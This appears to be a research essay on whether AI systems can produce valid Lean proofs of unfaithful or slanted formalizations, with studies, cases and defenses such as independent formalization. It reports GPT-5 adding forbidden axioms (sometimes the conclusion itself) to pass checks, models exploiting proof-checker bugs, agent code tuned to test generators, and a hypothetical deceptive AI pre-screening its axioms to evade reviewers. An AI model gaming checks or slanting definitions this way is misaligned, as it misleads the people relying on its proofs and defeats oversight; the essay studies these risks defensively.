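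Consistent axioms can still have consequences that few people would accept. In 1987, in one of the first published discussions of the argument, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel showed that the axioms lead to modal collapse, which means that everything true is necessarily true. For example, if it is raining, a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains. In Scott's version, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being, so being God-like necessarily implies every property that being has, including this one. Since a God-like being necessarily exists, it is necessarily raining. The same reasoning applies to everything people have done, including every lie they have told, so nobody could have done otherwise.

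Sobel exposed the problem by thinking of a consequence of the axioms that people would reject, which is that everything happens by necessity. The provers later confirmed that this follows from Gödel's axioms, and Benzmüller reports that it also follows from both repaired versions. But a program can't tell whether this is a good objection to the axioms. C. Anthony Anderson thought the axioms needed changing and published a version in 1990 that avoids the consequence. A philosopher who already believed that everything happens by necessity could keep the original axioms.

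The provers don't use the meaning of the word "positive", as a variation on the argument shows. If the axioms are rewritten to describe the non-positive properties, essentially the same proof establishes that a being with all of those properties necessarily exists. Benzmüller's collection includes this proof of an "Evil-like" being. Lean accepts both this proof and the one about God, so people have to decide which set of axioms, if either, is true.

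Software can help people notice a bad translation even when it causes no contradiction. Gödel wrote in a footnote that his axiom about combining positive properties should cover "any number of summands". Benzmüller and Scott formalized this literally in 2025, so the axiom also covered combining no properties, which gives a property that everything has. While moving the proofs to Lean, Benzmüller checked which axioms each one used. He found that the possibility of a God-like being, a major step in the argument, followed from this axiom and just one other. The literal axiom makes being God-like a positive property. If a God-like being were impossible, everything would have the negation of that property, so the literal axiom would make the negation positive too, which the other axiom forbids. Benzmüller thinks this is arguably more than Gödel intended, and the short proof no longer works if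 the axiom covers only combinations of at least one property. Benzmüller had helped write the formalization, and it took him about a year to notice the issue.

### Sen's liberal paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) also contains a formal result whose meaning people dispute. Its target is the idea that a society can respect both individual liberty and unanimous preferences. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* discusses Sen's best-known example, which concerns a single copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let another man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it wasted.

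Sen represents liberty as control over pairs of outcomes. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice should be his, so society ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it. The other man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice should be his, so society ranks his reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it, so society ranks those two options the same way. Society's preferences therefore form a cycle, and each of the three options is worse than another.

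Critics responded quickly. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, a history of the debate, begins with a reply that appeared in 1971. Bernholz questioned the result again in 1974, in *Is a paretian liberal really impossible*, and Sen answered in the same issue of the journal. That year the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights settle some facts about the world and leave society to choose only among the outcomes that remain, rather than ranking outcomes themselves. Later writers developed this idea by treating rights as permitted moves in a game.

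The two definitions can give different answers about whether someone's rights were respected. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a white or a blue shirt, and Ann wants them to match. She expects Bob to wear white, so she wears white too, but he wears blue. She would have preferred both of them in blue, which differs from the actual outcome only in the colour of her own shirt. Society has violated her right if it is control over which of those two outcomes occurs, but not if it is permission to choose her shirt, since nobody interfered with her choice.

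When rights are treated as moves in a game, the example of the novel no longer produces a circle. Each man decides whether to read it. The prude will decline and the other man will read it, though both would prefer the reverse. Sen's defenders can therefore say that liberty still conflicts with unanimous preference. His opponents can say that free people often end up with outcomes they all like less than an available alternative, and that this isn't a paradox about liberty.

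People have argued about Sen's paradox for fifty years without reaching agreement. Mapping Ignorance calls the literature impossible to summarize and singles out a recent theorem by Hun Chung, who let people describe the same events in different ways and found that the paradox could still arise. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. These results suggest that the paradox doesn't depend on small details of Sen's definition, but they don't show that his way of representing rights is correct.

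### What a machine could have found

An automated prover can search for a contradiction without knowing what the axioms are about. Leo-II found the contradiction in Gödel's axioms this way. Provers can now work quickly, and Benzmüller reports that six of them together proved 227 of the 294 theorems in his collection within ten seconds. A prover may miss a contradiction, but another kind of program can sometimes show that there is none by building a small example in which all the axioms are true.

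A proof assistant also catches missing premises. Greaves mentions that Harsanyi's theorems needed technical assumptions he had left implicit, and Lean would reject a proof with such a gap until somebody filled it. Lean might not catch an assumption that is part of the framework. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) identifies an implicit axiom in Arrow's theorem about voting and reports only one earlier paper that pointed it out, which Sen published more than forty years after the theorem. Whether Lean would have exposed that axiom depends on whether the person formalizing the theorem had to state it as a condition or had already built it into the definition of a collective ranking.

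None of these checks would have helped Sen against Harsanyi. The theorem is correct, the axioms are consistent, and the mistake, if there is one, comes when somebody reads "utility" as "wellbeing". A computer could instantly find the counterexample with 100 and 36 if somebody gave it separate symbols for utility and wellbeing and asked whether their sums always rank outcomes the same way. But Harsanyi's premises mention only the ranking of gambles, so somebody first had to think of adding the second symbol. Fleurbaey and Mongin added it in 2015, following a hint in Sen's criticism.

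A machine could help even less with Sen's paradox. It could verify that treating rights as control over pairs of outcomes leads to a circular ranking of outcomes, and that treating them as permitted moves doesn't, but these proofs wouldn't establish what a right is.

### Honest authors and deliberate deceivers

A deceptive AI's misleading formalizations would probably be harder to detect than these cases suggest. The AI could run the provers on its axioms before showing them to anyone, and remove every contradiction the provers found. Machines detect contradictions better than other flaws, so the flaws left for people to find would be the kind that Harsanyi's readers argued over for decades. The AI could also look for unwelcome consequences like modal collapse and adjust its axioms to avoid the ones its readers were likely to think of.

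An untrusted AI would also have an advantage in the argument that followed. Harsanyi rejected Sen's criticism, and decades later Greaves defended Harsanyi's position much better than he had. An AI could have a defence that good ready on the day it published the theorem. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that some economists accepted or ignored Sen's critique uncritically, and readers who liked the AI's conclusion might accept its defence just as uncritically.

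How quickly people notice a misleading formalization also depends on how much attention it gets. Several of the best economists of the last century worked on Harsanyi's theorem, while an AI could release hundreds of theorems at once, as OpenAI did in October. We also know about these three cases only because somebody eventually objected. If there are other misleading formalizations that nobody has ever noticed, these cases make detection look faster than it is.

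In other ways, the cases make detection look harder than it is. The dates show when an objection appeared in print, and somebody may have thought of it much earlier. Nobody had asked or paid the readers of the 1955 paper to look for a gap between utility and wellbeing. A reader who has been told that the author may be hostile could ask on the first day what each number measures, and could then work through the square-root example in a minute. When the AI system Aristotle proved an Erdős problem in 2025, a mathematician asked within about forty minutes whether the statement was right.

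Famous disputes are also an unusual sample because they are famous partly for lasting long. If a colleague spots a bad definition in a draft and the author fixes it, historians never hear about it. And if Greaves is right that "wellbeing" had no exact meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong, the long argument over his theorem isn't evidence that readers failed to see a mistake. We can't estimate how long detection usually takes, with or without a deceiver, from three cases chosen because people wrote a lot about them.

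A delay in noticing a misleading formalization matters more if people act on it in the meantime. Philosophers could argue about Gödel's axioms for half a century without much harm, because nobody was waiting to act on them. But if a health service had adopted Harsanyi's sum in 1955 to decide which patients to treat, believing that the sum measured their wellbeing, the service could have been using the wrong numbers for twenty years before Sen's objection appeared.

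## Whether AI systems produce valid proofs of the wrong statement

AI systems often write Lean statements that pass every check but don't mean what people asked for. Researchers have counted such cases in logic puzzles, textbooks and research mathematics, but know much less about why they happen. A model may be unable to translate a sentence correctly, it may make a careless mistake, or it may choose a wrong translation because that helps it reach some goal. Steering would require such a goal, which is much harder to observe than a wrong statement.

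### An experiment with 303 logic problems

Kim and colleagues looked for formalization gaming, in which an error in the translation lets a proof succeed that would fail under a faithful translation. They gave 303 logic problems from two public collections, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has premises and a conclusion in English. In one example, the cat is blue, anyone who is blue is nice, and the question is whether the cat is nice. The model writes the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. If it can prove neither, it can answer "Uncertain".

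Although these puzzles are much simpler than a philosophical argument, the models couldn't take their definitions from Mathlib and had to invent a formal term for every important word, as they would for a philosophical term like "blame".

In most of the experiment, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass and could revise them after reading Lean's error messages. Kim and colleagues put it under three levels of pressure:

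- In the baseline, the model chose its own answer.
- In the directed version, the prompt told the model which answer to prove, once for "true" and once for "false", and allowed it to report failure.
- In the nudged version, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and it left out the example of a model reporting failure.

If the premises are consistent, no single faithful translation can support both answers, so a model that proved both must have changed its translation between runs.

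Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the outputs, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the prompt asked for a proof of something that didn't follow, the models usually reported failure. GPT-5 seemed to prove both answers for as many as 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, but errors in the problems explained most of these cases. For example, one set of premises states both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Removing the faulty problems left at most four cases. The results on Multi-LogiEval were less clear, partly because some of its questions are ambiguous.

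The nudge may have had a small effect. Another AI model judged the wrong answers and found unfaithful formalizations behind 17 of 49 in the nudged version, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two versions. These numbers are small, and the nudge was weak because the model gained nothing by succeeding. The search also started mostly from wrong answers, so it could easily have missed unfaithful formalizations that happened to give the right answer.

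### When the model had to keep its own translation

Kim and colleagues also split the task into two stages. First the model wrote the axioms and the theorem and left the proof blank. Then it received the file again, along with the English problem, and had to fill in the proof. The researchers told it not to modify the axioms or the theorem, and compared the two files afterwards.

GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. Two of those runs involved faulty puzzles. In 59 of the other 105, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, so the proof only had to repeat it. In 17 runs GPT-5 added common-sense facts that weren't in the premises, and in 13 it made something up. In another 12 it added an axiom that contradicted the others, which made any conclusion provable.

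GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it was stuck. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not others. The runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the other runs on those problems.

DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms only twice. When it went wrong, it had usually mistranslated a premise in the first stage. Comparing the two files can't reveal this kind of mistake, because both files contain it.

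Case 177 from FOLIO shows how DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 differ. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. A proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals where the games take place wins the most medals at those games. DeepSeek-R1 chose a reading that it had noted would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the result, but GPT-5 still answered "Uncertain" because it recognized that the added axiom wasn't legitimate.

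DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its answer, "True", matches the answer key, so someone who graded only the answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong. The AI judge also missed the change.

This step is weak evidence of deliberate steering. Anyone who knows that the games were in Tokyo would take it without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 had no reason to favor any answer about who won the medals. Another case looks more like confusion than a plan. DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning also mentioned this reading and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it answered "True" when the correct answer was "False".

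Still, the medal case shows how an argument about blame could go wrong. An AI could use the same formal term for "the past and the laws made her lie" and "she couldn't have done otherwise". The theorem that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise would then be trivial.

Both models date from 2025, and current models are much more capable. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with newer models, though other researchers have tested how faithfully such models translate mathematics.

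### How often Lean accepts an unfaithful translation

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean without proving them. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed. The researchers counted it as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The table gives some of their results. (Only one judge graded the last two systems.)

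| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

When GPT-5.2 had the full set of tools, the judges rejected 67 of its translations. Three people reviewed all 67, and the majority found 54 of them unfaithful. So this system produced valid Lean with the wrong meaning for nearly a quarter of the 227 statements.

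Some of these errors are hard to see. According to one textbook, a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The system's Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation. But Mathlib defines the "inverse" of any matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so that the operation is always defined. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the Lean version is false. One AI judge and one of the three human reviewers still gave it 10 out of 10.

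Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but they also produced most of the unfaithful statements. Without any tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of those. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the judges' test rose from 9 to 76. The model can clear an error by changing what the statement means. The judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 or more, though the hardest statements probably also took the most steps.

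*LeanSide* (2026) describes the same problem in a system for checking students' proofs. If a student left out a step such as transposing a matrix, the formal version of her work wouldn't compile. The program then corrected the mistake, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when she was wrong. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A philosopher with a flawed argument would face a similar risk, because Lean might certify a better argument than the one she made.

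A proved statement can also be true but nearly irrelevant to the problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is 129. The system proved that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true whatever the problem was about. The paper estimates that only about 43% of 314 proved statements were faithful, although about 74% were correct and nontrivial. This estimate is rough because it is based on one person's check of 45 examples.

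The judge accepted 83% of the translations by the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, compared with about 21% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues then had two AI models review the 54 rejected translations that had compiled. The reviewers found only four real translation errors and attributed the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, defective textbook statements or both.

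We should expect this when errors are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones, so only 8% are correct. In general, if a system's translations are unfaithful at rate $e$, and the judge wrongly rejects a share $f$ of faithful ones and wrongly accepts a share $m$ of unfaithful ones, the share of its rejections that are correct is

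$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

These results may overstate how well the new models perform. Nobody reviewed the translations of theirs that the judge accepted, the textbooks are public and may have been in their training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. But a second test also suggests that strong models make fewer errors. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* looked for Lean statements that allow two answers to a problem that has only one. In one problem, some children share 12 candies and get 4 each, so there must be 3 children. The formal version required only that the number of children divide 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6. The test flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, compared with at least 6.1% for publicly available translation models. The test misses any wrong statement that allows only one answer,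 so the true rates are probably higher.

For textbook mathematics, then, formalizations that compile may be increasingly likely to match the original statements as models improve, though a model that is better at translating isn't necessarily more honest.

### Errors across whole libraries

A translation error can do more damage when an AI formalizes a whole book, because later theorems rely on earlier definitions. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that in early experiments, even with strong AI agents, a single unfaithful definition hidden in the project often undermined the meaning of every theorem the project was supposed to prove.

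Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used AI agents to formalize a textbook on solving differential equations numerically. The agents finished 84 of its 175 statements. An AI judge compared the Lean versions with the book, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 20. They agreed with all ten of the judge's favourable verdicts and eight of its ten unfavourable ones. The mistakes fell into patterns:

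- The agents formalized only part of a statement. One definition in the book covers three quantities, but the Lean version defined just one of them.
- They added conditions that weren't in the book, which made the theorem weaker.
- They replaced a general claim with a few cases. The book has a theorem about certain matrices of any size, and the agents proved seven theorems, for sizes 1 to 7.

Proving the first seven cases is a reasonable start, and it misleads people only if somebody reports that the agents proved the book's theorem. An AI could mislead people in the same way in ethics by proving that a principle holds in seven examples and reporting that "the principle holds". But some of the agents' changes made the book's claims stronger. Where the book says only that certain constants exist, the agents worked out suitable values.

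Competent people make translation mistakes too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. In seven other cases, the published theorem was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. The paper also mentions FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements whose maintainers had accepted 511 corrections for translation errors by October 2, 2026.

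Researchers use collections like these to test AI systems, and some contain many errors. *Ground False* audits ProofNet, a set of mathematics statements published with reference Lean translations. Of the 367 translations, 104 were mathematically false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false, which is 56% in total. The same method found unfaithful translations in six other collections, at rates from 4.8% to 60%. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a ProofNet translation that should have covered both real and complex numbers but covered only complex numbers.

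An earlier check, described in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), found mistakes in 118 of 371 ProofNet entries. The researchers read the statements, then ran an AI prover on them and checked whether its proofs exploited flaws they had missed. So a prover can exploit a flawed statement it didn't write, simply because it searches for any proof that works.

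These were reference translations, not attempts by an AI under test, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI systems make such errors. But they show that a false or distorted statement can stay in a public dataset for years, even when experts use the dataset to measure progress.

### What ProofGate checks

Developers often report how many problems their provers have solved. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu's *ProofGate* presents a tool that tests such claims by listing the axioms behind each proof, searching for forbidden commands, looking for counterexamples to the statement, and scoring how closely the Lean statement matches the English one.

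They applied it to 635 published proofs from two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Every proof passed the basic axiom check, but eleven of Kimina-Prover's failed a stricter standard because they used a command that makes Lean trust compiled code without checking it in the kernel. The score for how well formal statements match the English flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's problems in one standard test set. The test set supplied those statements, so the provers did not introduce the mismatches.

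The score is a crude measure of meaning because it depends on software that rates how similar sentences are. It came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found by hand, but two methods can give similar totals while flagging different problems. Yang and colleagues also found that the files a third developer had released as proofs contained only the original statements, with placeholders where the proofs should have been. Running Lean's check for unfinished proofs would reveal this immediately.

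Proofs about software can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) mentions an Anthropic report on using Claude to prove that parts of 123 open-source libraries never crash, under stated assumptions. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and Anthropic lists the adequacy of the specifications as a limit on its guarantees.

### Erdős problem 124 and the Navier-Stokes proof

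The best-known case of an AI proving an unintended statement is Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124, whose wording was missing a key hypothesis. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős catalogue, wrote in the discussion Nguyễn started that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Erdős posed the harder one in a 1996 paper with three other mathematicians, and the easier one by himself in two fairly obscure 1997 problem collections. Aristotle solved the easier version, and its proof appears to contribute nothing to the harder one.

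Bloom confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem as Erdős had posed it in at least one source. He speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. He also compared the proof's difficulty to that of a math competition problem, and doubted that many people had thought seriously about this version. People who heard that an AI had solved a problem open for thirty years could easily have thought that it had solved the harder version, though nobody has suggested that Aristotle was trying to mislead anyone.

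The dispute over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is instead about whether the paper's intermediate steps match its Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that some don't. For example, OpenAI's paper claims a bound on a function's first $m$ derivatives that uses $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, so it is weaker. In another place, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

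Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct, because the two arguments partly differ. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how hard a particular paper is to translate.

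In a small example of how this happens, they set out to show that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that falsely claimed the expression equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but a user might well have concluded that her original argument was right.

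Mathematicians who only want to know whether a theorem is true can tolerate this. It is a bigger problem in philosophy, where people often care more about the argument than the conclusion. For example, many people already believe that lying is usually wrong. If a philosopher offers a new argument for it and the AI proves the conclusion from other premises without telling her, she learns nothing about whether her argument works.

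### Ability, accident and motive

There is fairly strong evidence that AI systems can produce valid proofs of altered statements, and that developers can train models to look for weak statements. *Efficient Proof Generation* describes two small provers that earned a higher reward when one proof worked for two different answers. The purpose was to expose bad translations, but an AI exploiting weak statements would need much the same skill.

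Most of the mistakes look like accidents, because careful people make similar ones and the errors often help nobody. The program that corrected students' work was, if anything, too lenient. Kim and colleagues found that the same premise, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts", became a claim about someone in one run and about everyone in another.

There is some evidence for one motive, which is to pass the check. If a problem asks for every real number $x$ with $x^2=4$, a model can answer "every real number $x$ with $x^2=4$" and prove it correct. Lean accepts the proof, although the model hasn't solved the equation. According to *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, models learn this trick when their training rewards them for accepted proofs. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) mentions language models that found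 bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers and used those bugs to get defective proofs accepted. GPT-5's added axioms fit this motive, since it mostly added them after failing to find a proof.

None of these studies posed a philosophical question, so none shows an AI deliberately steering people on one. The directed version of the experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest. Its prompt specified the conclusion to prove, and the models usually reported failure rather than distort the premises. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not carry over to philosophy. In a logic puzzle, a model told to prove the wrong answer has to either give up or mistranslate something. A model told to prove that blame is compatible with determinism can instead adopt the conditional definition of ability, which many philosophers accept. This requires no mistranslation, so even a model that avoids mistranslating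 could steer readers this way.

Researchers could test this by asking a model to formalize questions about blame, welfare or rights, secretly telling some copies to favour one answer, and seeing whether philosophers could identify those copies from their definitions alone. This would measure the model's ability to steer answers undetected. To look for a motive, researchers would have to omit the instructions and check whether the model's definitions kept favouring the same side, perhaps on questions where an AI might have something at stake, such as whether people may shut it down.

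## Whether independent formalization exposes a distorted question

A reader may miss a slanted definition because she has nothing to compare it with. In independent formalization, several parties formalize the same informal question without seeing each other's work, then compare the results. An AI with a favourite answer would control only one of several versions. The comparison is most useful for finding omissions, such as when a formal language can't distinguish killing from letting die. If another party's language includes the distinction, the reader will see it even if she hadn't thought of it.

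The procedure has five steps:

1. People write the question in ordinary language before they consult any AI about it.
2. Several parties, who may be people or AI systems, each write definitions, axioms and a theorem without seeing the others' work.
3. Someone records all the statements so that nobody can quietly change one, and only then does anyone start on the proofs.
4. The parties compare their statements. They either prove that two statements are equivalent or list the cases where they differ.
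5. People trust a conclusion more if it follows from more of the reasonable formalizations, and they report the ones it doesn't follow from.

Nobody seems to have tried all five steps on a philosophical question, with or without a hostile participant. The evidence for the separate steps comes from mathematics, software and multiple-choice tests.

### Four answers about a copy on Mars

Suppose people ask this question about personal identity: "A machine records every detail of Anna's body, destroys the body and builds an exact copy on Mars. Is the woman on Mars Anna?" Three philosophers and an AI each formalize it. In the table, a person's mind "continues" Anna's if that person has Anna's memories and character because Anna had them.

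| Party | The woman on Mars is Anna if | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First philosopher | she has Anna's living brain | Not Anna | Neither is Anna |
| Second philosopher | her mind continues Anna's | Anna | Contradiction |
| Third philosopher | her mind continues Anna's and nobody else's does | Anna | Neither is Anna |
| AI | she is Anna's "successor" | Anna | Impossible to describe |

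The second philosopher's definition has a problem if the machine builds two copies, Beth and Carol. Her definition implies that both are Anna, so Beth is Carol, but they are two different women. Lean would certify that, under her definition, no machine could ever make two such copies, which is a good reason to reject the definition.

The AI avoids this contradiction by defining "successor" as a function that gives each person at most one later person. Its proof that Anna is on Mars is valid, and the definition looks routine. But its formalization, unlike those of the three philosophers, can't describe a second copy, and that case causes trouble for the simplest version of the view the AI supports. Someone who read only the AI's file would have had to think of the case herself.

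The first and third philosophers agree that if there are two copies, neither is Anna. Their agreement gives readers only some reason to believe this, because a fifth party might say that whichever copy the machine finished first is Anna. The parties disagree about a single copy, so people should report that the copy is Anna if a continuing mind without a rival is enough, but not if Anna needs the same brain.

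A majority vote shouldn't settle the matter, even though the single copy is Anna in three of the four versions. If two more believers in continuing minds had joined, the majority would have grown without any new argument. An AI could also submit ten slight variations on one definition. People therefore have to count distinct views instead of files, and deciding which views are distinct and reasonable takes philosophical judgment.

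### Testing whether two statements are equivalent

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains why proving that two formal statements imply each other doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. To show that the first fact implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second directly. Any two statements that a prover can prove will pass this test, so the test gets worse as provers improve. With some prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs that didn't mean the same thing. If an AI had proved its slanted theorem about blame and a philosopher had proved her own, the two theorems would also pass as equivalent.

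Li and colleagues count two statements as equivalent only if a chain of small permitted steps leads from each one to the other. A step can rearrange the logic, replace an expression with one that the library proves equivalent, change the variables, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping part of it. On 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements chosen to be difficult, their search program accepted none, while an earlier tool accepted 54. But the program recognized only about 66% of the equivalent pairs in a standard test set, so a failed match doesn't show that two statements differ. A version in which a language model writes the proofs, and each proof is then checked for forbidden steps, recognized 81% on a similar set.

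This works in mathematics partly because the library already contains thousands of equivalences that mathematicians accept. Li and colleagues assume that these equivalences reflect which formulas mathematicians think mean the same thing. Philosophers have no such library. Some would accept that a person deserves blame exactly when resentment towards him is fitting, but others would call that a controversial theory. An AI that wrote a library for them could make its own definition equivalent to everyone else's.

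The method also compares a candidate with a trusted formal version, so a candidate that repeats a mistake in that version passes. This is a real risk because many of ProofNet's reference translations were wrong.

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) propose Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, a test that doesn't need a trusted formal version. Like Peregrin and Svoboda's test, it judges a statement by what it implies and what implies it. A language model reads the English statement and writes probes, which are further statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. A prover then checks how the Lean version relates to each probe, and mismatches suggest that the translation has changed the statement's meaning.

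One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a highest value. The faithful version is that there is a point $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$. A careless translator might write that for every $y$ there is an $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$. This is trivially true, because $x$ can be $y$, and it doesn't imply that the function has a highest value.

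Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on DriftBench, a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements from six areas of mathematics. They made the distorted versions with mechanical rules, such as swapping "for every" and "there is". The method caught 89.6% of the distortions while wrongly flagging 3.0% of the faithful translations. A language model acting as a judge caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The method did worst on translations that used the wrong type of mathematical object, catching 66% of them.

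These results come from a workshop paper about mathematics only, and some of its numbers don't match. For instance, the breakdown of the benchmark adds up to 2,132 pairs. The theory also has a gap. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would write. The careless and faithful versions of the theorem about highest values are both true, so they are equivalent by this definition. The method can only tell them apart when its prover, which gets 30 seconds for each probe, fails to find a proof that exists. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should review first, not to replace the experts.

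People could also write probes for the question about Anna. One could check that she is still Anna after a night's sleep, and another that her identical twin isn't Anna. All four parties' definitions would pass both probes. A probe about a second copy would distinguish the definitions, but the parties might not agree on the right result.

If an AI knows the probes in advance, it can write a definition that passes them but is wrong in other cases. Something similar happened in a 2026 competition for fast matrix software, in which many participants used AI coding agents. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five leading programs passed every official accuracy test, but each failed at least once on new inputs from the same generator. Four of them contained special code for the kinds of matrices the generator produced.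 People should therefore keep their probes secret until the parties have submitted their definitions.

### Fixing the statements before the proofs

When GPT-5 got stuck on a proof in the experiment with logic puzzles, it sometimes added the conclusion as an axiom. People can catch this kind of change by recording a hash of each statement. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it will almost certainly differ if anyone alters a single character. Fountoulakis and colleagues describe Townsend's catalogue of problems in numerical linear algebra, which records these hashes. The catalogue also requires two reviewers other than the author to approve each statement before anyone writes a Lean proof of it.

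Fountoulakis and colleagues follow a similar rule in their library of numerical mathematics. AI agents check separately whether the Lean statement implies the textbook claim and whether the textbook claim implies the Lean statement. In the more thorough reviews, one agent translates the Lean statement back into prose without seeing the textbook, and another compares the two. If the prover later needs a different definition, the reviewers have to start again. Fountoulakis and colleagues add that separate reviews "can still share the same mistake".

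Settling the statements first also stops people from keeping the formalizations that gave a welcome answer and revising the rest. It is less effective against an AI that can foresee what its definitions will imply. For example, the AI that defined "successor" as a function wouldn't have needed to change its statement later.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the back-translation. A model translates a rule from English into a formal language, back into English, and into the formal language again, and a program checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the check changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. But if the model always translates "selfish" as "doing what one wants", the two formal versions will match. The check can catch occasional mistakes, but people need a second party to detect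 a consistent bias.

### Mistakes that several parties share

Suppose each of $n$ formalizers has a chance $q$ of missing a distortion. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss it is $q^n$. With three formalizers who each miss 20% of distortions, this is only 0.8%. But there may also be a chance $c$ that something misleads all of them at once, such as a textbook they have all read. The chance that nobody notices is then

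$$c+(1-c)q^n.$$

If $c$ is 5%, the chance rises from 0.8% to 5.8%. Adding seven more formalizers lowers it only to 5.0%, while halving $c$ lowers it to 3.3%. At that point, finding formalizers who think differently is better than finding more of them.

Software engineers have tried a similar defense since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer uses the majority answer. The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made them cheap to write.

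Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threat that an anti-missile system should intercept. The researchers told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

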